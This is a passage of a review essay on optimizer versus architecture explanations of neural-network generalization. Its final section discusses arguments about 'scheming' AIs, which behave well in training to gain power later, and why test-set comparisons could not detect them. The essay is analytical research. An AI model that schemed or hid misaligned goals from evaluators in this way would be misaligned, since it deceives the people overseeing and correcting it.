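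The effect is much larger on the digits with patches, at equal training loss. A red patch marked every 0, and a green patch marked every 1 and 2. SGD's predictions agreed with a linear model's on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for Adam. This is good evidence of different biases, though Vasudeva and colleagues used only one learning rate for each optimizer. The experiment also measures what happens when the patches change sides, a change that the training data gave no sign of.

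### Whether tuning explains Adam's advantage

The task that combines digits and photographs is a weaker comparison. Each image had a 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Adam's worst-group accuracy was higher than SGD's but still far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both networks relied mainly on the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam, so both networks had learned something about the vehicles, and Adam's had learned more.

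However, Vasudeva and colleagues started SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, while 0.1 is common for training residual networks. If large steps change which features SGD learns, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found, a run with very small steps is a poor guide to how SGD normally behaves.

Tuning also favoured Adam on the two real image tasks, because Vasudeva and colleagues took SGD's settings from earlier work but tried four combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for Adam. Even so, Adam's lead on these tasks was smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead was much larger on the two language tasks, but the gap in average accuracy was also much larger on CivilComments, where SGD reached 73.0% and Adam 83.7%. SGD often has trouble training language models, so it may simply have fitted this task badly. All four tasks also started from pretrained networks, while Claim B is about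 randomly initialized ones.

The experiment on the 50-bit task is the best controlled. Eight bits determined the label by a fairly complicated rule, and one other bit agreed with the label 90% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues searched over learning rates for each optimizer, compared the networks at the lowest training loss both had reached, and averaged over five random starts. SGD made almost five times as many test errors as Adam.

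Much of that gap depended on the starting weights. With three other ways of initializing them, SGD's accuracy was between 95.0% and 96.1%, and Adam's was between 97.3% and 98.1%. Adam's lead fell from 8.3 percentage points to between 1.7 and 3.1. When nine bits determined the label instead of eight, Adam reached 94.2% accuracy and SGD reached 83.5%. The optimizer therefore had an effect that a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain, but the size of that effect depended heavily on other choices. The network had fewer than 2,000 weights for 10,000 training examples, whereas the debate about volume concerns heavily overparameterized networks.

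These results don't show that Adam's bias is better in general. Vasudeva and colleagues say that they chose tasks where SGD's preference for simple functions hurts, and that it may help on new examples from the same source. Their results also add to the doubts about flatness. Adam did better than SGD on most of their tasks, although a 2020 study they cite, by Zhou and colleagues, found that Adam converged to sharper minima. They also cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), who report that flat minima can go with worse predictions when the test data differ from the training data.

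### Optimizers that reduce forgetting

Pascanu and colleagues go further and propose designing optimizers for the kind of solution they produce. Their argument concerns *preconditioners*. A preconditioner is a matrix P that changes the direction of each step:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − ηP∇L(θ_(t−1)).

Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it only rescales the step for each weight. Shampoo, another optimizer, uses a fuller matrix that also accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradient of another. Pascanu and colleagues expected Shampoo to make fewer unnecessary changes to the weights and so to disturb less of what a network has already learned.

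Pascanu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. In each of ten trials, the networks trained with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights. The researchers tuned each optimizer separately and used the test error to decide when to stop training on each version. After training on all three versions, the Shampoo networks did best on average across them. The activity of their hidden neurons also varied along fewer independent directions, which left more room for later tasks.

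In another test, networks were trained on only the digits 0 and 1, then only 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair's images. By the end, the network trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't close the gap, so overly large steps probably weren't the cause.

These are small demonstrations, and Pascanu and colleagues describe them as closer to thought experiments. They report the effects only as plots and didn't match the networks' training losses. Separate tuning makes an unfair choice of learning rate less likely, but stopping based on test error leaves the networks at different stages of fitting.

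More importantly, how much a network forgets depends on its weights as well as the function it computes, as it did for the two transformers trained on modular addition. Less forgetting is therefore compatible with Claim B.

### Moving a bias from the architecture to the optimizer

Another example from Pascanu and colleagues blurs the line between architecture and optimizer. It starts from a method called Power-propagation, which replaces each weight θ with a power of another number φ. In the simplest case, θ = φ|φ|. A gradient step changes φ by −2η|φ| times the gradient with respect to θ. That in turn changes θ by about 2|φ| times as much, or

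−4η|θ| × (gradient with respect to θ).

Weights near zero therefore hardly move. If two weights are 1 and 0.01 and have equal gradients, the first moves 100 times as far. Training tends to leave many weights close to zero, and deleting them reduces accuracy only slightly.

Pascanu and colleagues point out that keeping θ and using a preconditioner proportional to |θ| gives the same behaviour. So whether the preference for few large weights belongs to the architecture or the optimizer depends on how we parameterize the network.

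This is awkward for Claim B. Suppose we draw φ at random and set θ = φ|φ|. The prior and posterior over functions are the same whether we describe the network by φ or by θ. But plain gradient descent on φ takes different steps from plain gradient descent on θ, so the two will generally find a given function with different probabilities, and they can't both match the posterior exactly. The difference could still be small for ordinary networks, and we can't estimate its size from this argument.

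### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that has spread quickly because it trains language models fast. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, list DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. They argue that Muon loses a useful bias in exchange for its speed.

Muon treats the weights between two layers as a matrix, breaks each update into independent directions, and gives every direction about the same strength. If an update has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes both about 1. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version that is easier to analyse, makes the strengths exactly equal and doesn't use momentum.

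The consequence is clearest in a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights. Suppose the correct function has two components with strengths of 4 and 1. Gradient descent learns them one after the other, in times proportional to 1/s for a component of strength s, so the stronger one takes a quarter as long. Spectral gradient descent makes both grow as

min(t², s),

where t is time. At t = 1 both components have reached 1 and the weaker one is complete. The stronger one is complete at t = 2. Gradient descent thus passes through a simpler function on its way to the final one, and spectral gradient descent doesn't.

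Both methods end at the same function in this example. How they get there matters only if training stops early or the data don't fully determine the function. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simplified form of attention, where gradient descent develops one attention head at a time. On a task that needed only two of the 20 available heads, gradient descent used two and Muon used all 20.

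### Digits with an extra pixel

To test this on a more ordinary network, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed the label. A small convolutional network could then learn the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. They searched over learning rates for each optimizer, tested the networks on images without the pixel throughout training, and recorded the best accuracy each network reached.

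SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. On images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with SGD ended up following the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. The pattern for SGD held when training continued for 100 passes instead of 10. A simple classifier could read either feature from the last hidden layer of each network, so both networks had learned both features but differed in how much weight they gave to each.

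This helps explain the results of Vasudeva and colleagues. If SGD learns the strongest feature first, it will do badly when that feature is spurious and well when it is the right one. In the pixel experiment, Adam could also do worse than SGD. The coloured patch and the faint pixel are both spurious, but they differ in strength, so neither optimizer is reliably better at ignoring spurious features.

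The learning-rate search makes poor tuning an unlikely explanation. But comparing each network at its best point in training doesn't ensure that the networks have the same training loss, and in practice, choosing that point would require images without the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues mostly show the size of the effect in plots.

### Unseen combinations

Their second task comes closest to testing which of the functions that fit the training data an optimizer finds. It had seven input sources, each of which represented four numbers in its own way, and seven output channels. The network had to map each number to a fixed vector that was the same for every source and channel. It had a separate linear layer for each source and each channel, with one shared layer in between. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel.

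SGD and spectral gradient descent both reached an essentially perfect fit on those 14, but only SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35. The shared layer in SGD's network had a rank of about four, the smallest that can do the task, while the other network used many more directions. Both networks fitted the data, so slow training can't explain the difference, but Dragutinović and colleagues give no learning-rate search for the task.

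One proposed explanation for SGD's success is that a shared solution serves many routes through the network, each a combination of source and channel. Many training examples therefore push its weights the same way, so it grows faster than separate solutions do. Spectral gradient descent cancels this advantage by making its updates equally strong in all directions.

Nobody sampled the posterior for this task, but random sampling with an infinitely wide network would fail for the same reason as in matrix factorization. The sources and channels have independent random weights, so the NNGP kernel between an unseen combination and every training combination is zero. SGD therefore generalized where this posterior can't. Spectral gradient descent's failure is closer to what random sampling would produce. But here too, the test covers only cases that training left out entirely, and the network is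 linear.

### A transformer that counts in circles

The third task used a small transformer and sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. A skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The transformer trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was tested on a skip of −2. After 40,000 steps, SGD had learned the unseen skip nearly as well as the skip of 2, while Muon did badly on it and Adam and AdamW also failed.

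The result held after some changes, including a different held-out skip and more attention heads. But SGD struggled with smaller attention heads, and it also failed when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization, or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have. Most language models use all three, so this experiment is weak evidence about them.

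SGD learned the task only after Dragutinović and colleagues gave the first layer a learning rate five times that of the second. They had some success with AdamW by switching on the network's weights gradually, one head at a time, but this also depended strongly on the learning rate. These results support their idea that gradual learning can help a network find a shared rule, but not a general ranking of the optimizers.

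### Faster training and better generalization

Muon is popular because it lowers the loss quickly, and that can look like better generalization. If two optimizers run for the same number of steps, the faster one will often have a lower test error simply because it has learned more. This may partly explain the large gap on CivilComments. In the task with seven sources, however, the faster optimizer fitted the training data sooner but generalized worse.

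Comparing networks at equal training loss removes most of the effect of speed, but the result can depend on the loss chosen. On the 50-bit task, Adam's accuracy was 97.9% at the lowest loss that both optimizers reached and 99.2% at the end of training, while SGD's stayed at about 89.5%. A comparison at equal loss leaves out what Adam gained by reaching a lower loss, just as sorting networks into loss bins hid part of SGD's advantage over guess-and-check. Vasudeva and colleagues report both figures, so readers can separate that gain from the difference at equal loss.

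This distinction matters when a network trains on the same examples many times. If training never repeats an example, the question is different, because each new batch is also a test on unseen data.

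## Whether optimizer effects are second-order corrections

Changing the optimizer, batch size or starting weights can more than double a network's test errors, yet Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. Both can be true, because whether an effect is second-order depends on the question and on how one measures the difference.

### Two questions about generalization

The phrase "second-order" goes back to a distinction that Mingard, Rees and colleagues draw in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The first-order question is why overparameterized networks generalize at all, and the second-order question is how to improve a network that already does. They trace the first to the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why networks with so many parameters don't overfit.

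There is good reason to think that gradient descent isn't the whole answer to the first question. Like neural networks, the NNGP and related methods can memorize random labels yet still generalize on datasets such as CIFAR-10, and their test error can fall as their capacity grows. It would be odd if networks and these methods avoided overfitting for entirely different reasons.

Their examples of research on the second question include the work on batch size by Keskar and colleagues, who themselves pointed out that their results weren't about overfitting.

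However, Mingard and colleagues also include improvements to the architecture, such as adding max-pooling, in the second question. By this definition, a second-order effect can be very large. The gap of 33 percentage points between the Inception network and the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 counts as second-order, since both did far better than guessing.

### One difference on three scales

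Mingard and colleagues use "second-order" in two ways. When they compare the optimizer distribution with the posterior, they mean the probabilities roughly agree on a logarithmic scale. When they compare plain gradient descent with SGD, they mean the difference in test error is small compared with the gap between a network that generalizes and one that doesn't.

A made-up example shows how far these measures can differ. Suppose only two functions matter on a test set of 100 images in two classes, one that makes no errors and one that makes ten. The posterior gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the optimizer finds them with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

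| Measure | Posterior | Optimizer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the two functions | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | A factor of 9, when the average function has a probability of about 10^(−30) |
| Gain over guessing | 49 points | 41 points | 16% smaller |
| Test error | 1% | 9% | 9 times as many errors |

The same thing happens with real networks. When Mingard and colleagues raised Adam's batch size from 32 to 512, the mean test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. Guessing would give 50% error, so the gain over guessing fell by about 3%, from 48.87 to 47.33 points. But the number of errors rose by a factor of about 2.4.

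The gain over guessing suits the first question, because a learner with no inductive bias would do no better than guessing. The number of errors matters more to someone choosing between two trained networks. The logarithmic scale can show that two methods favour the same small set of functions, but it doesn't usefully limit how much their test errors can differ.

### How much of the gain random sampling achieves

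If the architecture's prior answers the first question, random weights that fit the training data should achieve most of the gain that training achieves. In terms of test accuracy, their share is

(random sampling − guessing) / (training − guessing).

None of the studies below calculates this share, so the table applies the formula to their published averages. "Random" means guess-and-check for Peleg and Hein, the Wang–Landau estimate for Pakman and colleagues, and the NNGP posterior for Mingard and colleagues. "Training" means SGD, except for Pakman and colleagues, whose figures are for full-batch Adam.

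| Experiment on MNIST | Guessing | Random | Trained | Random's share of the gain | Random's errors ÷ trained errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, 16 images | 50% | 82.8% | 96.3% | 32.8/46.3 = 71% | 4.6 |
| Pakman and colleagues, 30 images | 10% | 28.5% | 58.7% | 18.5/48.7 = 38% | 1.7 |
| The same network, 300 images | 10% | 66.6% | 83.2% | 56.6/73.2 = 77% | 2.0 |
| The same network, 600 images | 10% | 75.0% | 88.5% | 65.0/78.5 = 83% | 2.2 |
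| Mingard and colleagues, 10,000 images | 50% | 98.39% | 98.12% | 48.39/48.12 = 101% | 0.9 |
| The same, with 20% random labels | 50% | 94.2% | 86.6% | 44.2/36.6 = 121% | 0.4 |

The results for binary networks support the architecture explanation as an answer to the first question. In the six combinations of network and dataset that Pakman and colleagues tested, random sampling's share was 38–51% with 30 images and 83–91% with 600. The share rose with each increase in the number of images, except that it fell from 88% to 83% between 300 and 600 images for the deeper network on MNIST.

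Yet with 600 images, random sampling for the MNIST network in the table still produced more than twice as many errors as training did. The optimizer's contribution was therefore small for the first question but large for the second.

Comparisons between studies are less informative. Random sampling's share was higher with Peleg and Hein's 16 images than with Pakman and colleagues' 30, but Peleg and Hein's networks only had to distinguish two easy digits. A share above 100% means training did worse than the posterior. With random labels, SGD lost 7.6 of the posterior's 44.2 points, or 17%, which is hard to dismiss as a second-order correction.

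The 71% share also depends on using guessing as the baseline. If a crude rule could already tell 0s from 7s with 80% accuracy, random sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiment would beat that rule by 2.8 points and SGD would beat it by 16.3, so the share would fall to 17%. Guessing is a fair baseline for asking why networks generalize at all, but it is too low for asking why they do better than simpler methods.

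### Why the shares need not add up

The gain in Peleg and Hein's experiment can be credited 71% to the architecture and 29% to SGD only if the two contribute independently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing gives 50% accuracy, random sampling with a helpful prior gives 70%, training with an unhelpful prior gives 55%, and training with the helpful prior gives 95%. If we count the prior first, it contributes 20 of the 45 points and training contributes 25. If we count training first, it contributes only 5 points and the prior contributes 40. Training's share is either 56% or 11%, because 20 points appear only when we combine the two. The calculations in the table count the prior first, so they include any gain that requires both in the optimizer's share.

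Peleg and Hein's experiment with starting weights shows a real interaction of this kind. In this debate, the distribution of starting weights counts as part of the architecture, yet changing its scale raised SGD's accuracy by 12.7 points but barely changed the prior over functions.

An architecture also determines which functions training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. In theory, these networks can compute anything a computer can. But the gradient often fades over many steps, so gradient descent may be unable to find some functions that the networks can express.

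Pascanu and colleagues make a similar point about network size. Larger networks may generalize better because they have more solutions close to their starting weights. If those weights are small, gradient descent will tend to find a solution with small weights. An optimizer that took very large steps, or didn't search locally at all, would lose this benefit. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helped SGD but not guess-and-check, although Pakman and colleagues found that width also helped random sampling slightly.

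The optimizer may also weaken the prior's influence. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose suggest this is one reason adaptive optimizers such as Adam sometimes generalize worse than SGD. They compare adaptive optimizers to natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions instead of how far it moves the weights. Simple functions have an advantage because they take up so much of weight space, and measuring distance by predictions partly removes it. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain how the optimizer affects generalization, since Vasudeva and colleagues found several tasks on which Adam generalized better than SGD.

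### Whether a biased prior is necessary, and whether it is enough

The experiments with tanh networks are the best evidence that a good prior can be necessary, since SGD couldn't make up for a weaker bias towards simple functions.

But a good prior isn't always enough for SGD to generalize well. SGD generalized badly when Liu and colleagues started it from weights that had memorized random labels, and it did much worse than the posterior when 20% of the training labels were random.

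A simplicity bias in the prior is also not always necessary. In matrix factorization, widening the network removes the prior's preference for low-rank tables, yet gradient descent from tiny starting weights can still recover the hidden table. The architecture is still essential, because splitting the table into a product of two matrices changes the path of training so that strong directions grow first. If gradient descent adjusted the table's entries directly, starting from zero, its solution would be a combination of the training measurements, as in the linear model that Zhang and colleagues studied, and it would predict zero for every direction the measurements had missed.

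"The architecture explains generalization" and "the prior explains generalization" are different claims, because the architecture could also help through the path of training. Claim C, that the architecture explains generalization and the optimizer adds only small corrections, relies on the prior. Evidence that architecture matters therefore supports Claim C only if the architecture helps through the prior.

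### What average accuracy can hide

All of these shares use test examples from the same source as the training data. An optimizer that has little effect on this measure can still have a large effect on other measures.

The task with seven input sources and seven output channels is an extreme case. A test on the combinations used in training would show no difference between SGD and spectral gradient descent, but only SGD got the unseen combinations right.

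The experiment on digits with an extra pixel raises the same problem in a nonlinear network. The digit and the pixel agreed on every training image. Dragutinović and colleagues then made them disagree and found that the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. An ordinary test set couldn't have revealed this difference, because the digit and the pixel would agree there too.

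Defenders of the architecture explanation can fairly reply that this is a separate question. If two features agree throughout the training data, the data don't determine which one is right, and neither optimizer has failed to generalize in the usual sense. But this reply limits the explanation to new examples from the same source. Mingard and colleagues' comparisons also can't rule out differences of this kind, because they identify a function only by its labels on 50 or 100 ordinary test examples.

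The opposing view is largely about this. Pascanu and colleagues complain that researchers have focused too much on generalization to similar data. One could accept the architectural answer to the first question and still agree with them that optimizers lead to different kinds of solution.

### Architecture as the default explanation

Nobody has compared training with random sampling for a large language model, or for most other networks in practical use. Mingard has proposed treating the architecture as the default explanation in these cases, partly because the hypothesis that combines Claims A and B is simple. Mingard also points out that convolutional networks usually beat fully connected ones on images, even though people train both with the same kinds of optimizer, and that some apparent effects of optimizer settings turned out to be effects of training time.

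The point about training time doesn't help the architecture explanation much, because the posterior involves no training and an effect of training time is still a departure from it. Comparing architectures under the same optimizer also provides weak evidence, because the better architecture could have a better prior or could be better suited to gradient descent. The max-pooling experiment is more convincing because the NNGP improved without any training.

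The choice between Adam and SGD may well affect accuracy less than the choice between a convolutional network and a fully connected one, but that wouldn't show that gradient descent itself has a small effect. Both optimizers follow gradients from a random start, so they could share a large bias that random sampling lacks.

The default is reasonable for tasks like those researchers have tested, such as small image-classification problems with clean labels and thousands of training examples. It is harder to defend for large models. Mingard, Rees and colleagues themselves write that SGD probably enables feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the data. They expect this to be an important part of why networks beat other methods on large datasets. They could still call the progress they credit to optimizer biases second-order, but then the default would leave out much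 of what makes large models useful.

### What would change each side's mind

Mingard and colleagues proposed a test of their own view in 2021. They wrote that SGD would be an important source of inductive bias if the posterior and the optimizer distribution were significantly different. The experiment with random labels meets that condition for one task, and Peleg and Hein's results meet it for very small training sets.

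Those who think architecture answers the first question would need to see a larger failure before abandoning that view. The clearest failure would be an ordinary nonlinear network that generalizes well after training on plenty of natural data, while its posterior does little better than guessing. Matrix factorization and the task with seven sources come close, but they use linear networks and test only what the training data left out. It would be weaker evidence against the view if random sampling's share of the gain levelled off or fell as training sets grew beyond 600 images, especially on tasks with many classes.

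Those who credit the optimizer should change their minds if accurate samples from a finite network's posterior made as few errors as networks from well-tuned training. A direct test would be to repeat, with larger training sets, Peleg and Hein's experiment in which they used SGD to train guessed networks further. If the improvement they found disappeared, the main evidence for a useful optimizer bias would apply only when data are scarce.

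Even that result would not refute Pascanu and colleagues' broader claim, because it concerns more than test error. To refute it, researchers would have to tune several optimizers equally well, compare them at the same training loss, and find that the networks also behaved alike on unfamiliar data and during further training.

None of these tests can settle the matter unless the two sides agree beforehand on a baseline, a measure and a test set. Otherwise, one side could report the 600-image result as 83% of the gain and the other as 2.2 times the errors.

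## What alignment researchers have inferred from the claim

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, worry about systems that behave well in training and badly afterwards. Training data can't rule this out, because functions that fit the data equally well can differ on any other input. If Claim B is right and training selects among those functions roughly by volume, researchers could in principle estimate which goals or behaviours it will favour by studying networks with random weights, without tracking the details of training.

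### Volume without "Bayesian" or "Kolmogorov"

In the post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, Skalse (2020) recommended the sampling results to alignment researchers. Skalse, who co-wrote two of the three papers in the post, argued that future AI systems may well contain neural networks, so we need to predict how networks behave in new situations. One example was the risk of mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the one its designers intended. Skalse called understanding inductive bias the key to such questions but didn't estimate how large the risk is.

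John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, went further in a later review of the post. Wentworth described training as drawing random weights on the condition that they perform optimally, and concluded that good generalization must come mostly from the prior. Wentworth also applied this description to overparameterized optimization in general. Experiments on small image and text tasks are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and Mingard and colleagues' own experiment with random labels is a counterexample to it.

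SGD doesn't itself apply Bayes' rule, and *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* (2021) calls the "Bayesian" description reasonable but not the most direct one. It accepts the claim about volume and restates Claims A and B in those terms.

In the comments on the same post, Wentworth called it extremely misleading to say that functions with low Kolmogorov complexity have large volumes, because the experiments used measures that detect only some kinds of pattern. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity wasn't the best measure and explained that the term came from the theoretical bound. The post's own example, a parity function that checks whether an image has an even number of black pixels, has a short program but very little volume. So networks that pursue a goal needn't have a large volume, even if the goal can be stated briefly in words or code.

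### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument that would benefit from estimates of volume. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed AI would be a schemer if it were trained with standard methods, somewhat more capable than humans, and aware of its own situation.

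Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI whose goal is to collect gold coins will do well. So will one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, if it works out that collecting coins now will protect its goal from further training and let it make paperclips later. Many other long-term goals would lead to the same behaviour. Carlsmith sets out the argument roughly as follows:

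1. AIs that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals could motivate scheming, provided that doing well in training is a good way to gain power.
3. So, among the AIs that earn high reward, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, because the last step treats every AI that earns high reward as equally likely. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose the Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith also imagines that scheming goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of possible goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, and large models train for far more steps than that.

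Carlsmith is instead persuaded by a looser version of the counting argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, Carlsmith says that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers comes down to some version of this argument.

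The sampling results play only a small part in this reasoning. Hubinger and Hebbar (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, asked how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If SGD acts like random sampling, the order in which a model acquires its abilities shouldn't matter. Carlsmith treats the work of Mingard and colleagues as weak evidence that the order doesn't matter, but guesses that it does.

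Carlsmith also thinks scheming is more likely if the order in which a model learns things matters. Schemers have to do extra reasoning, which can hurt their performance, so a direct comparison of finished models probably favours non-schemers. A schemer is most likely to appear if the model acquires a suitable goal early and later training doesn't change it. On Carlsmith's view, stronger evidence for Claim B would therefore be mildly reassuring.

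Claim A also has a limited role. Carlsmith mentions the evidence that random networks favour simple functions but hasn't investigated it in depth. He suspects the theoretical bound is nearly trivial and finds the experiments with Lempel–Ziv complexity more informative.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. Far more functions overfit than generalize, because a function that generalizes has to give particular answers on new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answers.

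Alignment researchers give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. If all of these were equally likely, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but networks trained on this task generalize.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%. They reject the principle altogether and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

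Belrose and Pope also object to counting possible goals instead of functions. If an AI had a separate component that stored its goal, perhaps we could treat that component's contents as a random draw. But they think training is unlikely to produce such a component, because machinery that can serve any goal is inefficient. They regard a goal as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so they see no separate set of goals to count.

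The objection defeats the strict counting argument, which infers a probability from numbers alone. It doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, because refuting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The objection requires only that networks generalize, whether because of the architecture or the optimizer, so it doesn't depend on the sampling results.

### Counting weight settings instead

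Evan Hubinger and others replied in the comments that a proper counting argument counts settings of the weights, not functions. Simple functions leave more of the weights free to take any value, so more settings compute them. Settings that generalize can therefore outnumber settings that overfit, and the argument no longer makes the absurd prediction that networks should overfit.

A perceptron with two binary inputs and a threshold can compute 14 functions. Counting functions gives each one the same probability, but their volumes in parameter space can differ. In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reader calculated these volumes with the two weights and the threshold uniformly distributed over the same range around zero. The function that always answers 1 takes up 13/48 of the parameter space, while the function that answers 1 only when both inputs are 1 takes up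 1/48.

The sampling results settle this part of the dispute, whichever side is right about SGD. Peleg and Hein's guessed networks did much better than chance on average without any gradient descent. They would have done no better than chance if all the functions that fit the training set were equally likely.

Counting weight settings also avoids the principle of indifference at the start of training, because programmers draw the initial weights at random. But we need Claim B, or something close to it, to get from the volume of weight space that schemers occupy to the probability that training produces one, and that step is doubtful. Hubinger also conceded that researchers don't understand weight space well enough to do the count.

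*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to make a related point, that a "random" choice has no definite meaning until we know how it is made. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint from the whole disc. For neural networks, Claim B would supply the procedure, which is guess-and-check.

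One reader of that post proposed much the same prior, over every possible setting of the weights in an enormous transformer. The reader argued that some settings would produce a superintelligent AI, but that only a tiny fraction of those AIs would be friendly. The post's author found this prior more reasonable than the alternatives, but replied that evolution often produces legs even though hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Whether this analogy works depends on how closely training resembles random sampling, so the disagreement is about Claim B, and neither person offers evidence on it.

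### How much volume would schemers have?

Even if Claim B were exactly true, the answer would depend on volumes that nobody has measured. In the notation used earlier, where r is how much more often training finds something than its volume would suggest,

odds of a schemer = (volume of schemers / volume of non-schemers) × (r for schemers / r for non-schemers).

Both volumes include only weights that do well in training. Under Claim B, the second ratio is close to 1, but the claim doesn't specify the first ratio.

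One of Carlsmith's calculations shows how sensitive the first ratio could be. If an AI has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, picking out one takes about 50 bits. Carlsmith allows one weight per bit and concludes that a schemer saves very few weights by being free to have a simpler goal, since 50 is a tiny fraction of a model's trillion. This is reasonable if simplicity helps by freeing weights for other uses. But under Claim B, each bit that must take a particular value halves the volume, so 50 bits reduce it by a factor of about 10^15.

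The same rule applies to any extra machinery that scheming requires. As a made-up example, suppose a non-schemer needs 50 bits to fix its goal. A schemer can have any goal, but needs c bits to work out when to behave well and when to stop. The odds of a schemer are 2^(50−c) to 1. If c is 40, schemers are about 1,000 times as likely as non-schemers, and if c is 60, they are about a thousandth as likely. The conclusion therefore depends on a difference of 20 bits, which is very small for a model with a trillion weights.

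Belrose and Pope give reasons to think that simplicity bias disfavours the extra machinery. Networks tend to implement functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, which fits what De Palma and colleagues proved about random networks. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. In a more recent comment exchange, Steven Byrnes replied that an AI powerful enough to worry about would already be capable of planning and deception. If we assume those abilities, scheming may require little extra machinery. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of c.

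Another participant in that exchange asked what counting contributes once we weight the possibilities by simplicity, and cited a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless strange strategies would also have fitted those episodes. This result is encouraging about ordinary mistakes in learning a goal, but Byrnes pointed out that such simple agents are far from being able to scheme, so the example can't show what training would favour in an AI that could.

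### Why the existing experiments don't measure this

The comparisons between SGD and the posterior can't detect schemers. Mingard and colleagues identify functions only by the labels they assign to ordinary test examples. A schemer deliberately behaves well on those examples, so this method would group it with a well-behaved network. The two could occupy very different volumes of parameter space, and SGD could strongly favour one of them, without changing the results.

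Measuring the volume around individual trained networks runs into a similar problem. Belrose's later paper with Scherlis, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measures this volume and proposes a version of Claim B that applies only between separate regions of low loss. The probability that training ends in a region would be proportional to the region's volume, even if training didn't sample evenly within it. That would be enough to compare how likely training is to produce schemers and non-schemers, if they occupied separate regions and we could measure every region. But the method compares predictions only on a chosen set of inputs. Unless those inputs include situations in which a schemer would act differently, the volume around a well-behaved network could include schemers.

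A further difficulty is that Claim B describes training from random weights on a fixed set of examples, while Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs that developers first train to predict data and then adjust by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained network, and the AI's own actions affect which examples it learns from. Liu and colleagues' experiment with networks that had first memorized random labels showed that the starting point can matter a lot, even with a fixed training set.

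Belrose and Pope point out that one common form of reinforcement learning, which penalizes the AI for moving too far from the original model, is a kind of Bayesian inference. The reward acts as the evidence, but the prior is the pretrained model's distribution over outputs, not the distribution over functions that random weights produce. So even if we knew exactly how much of weight space schemers occupy, we couldn't infer from that how likely reinforcement learning is to produce one.
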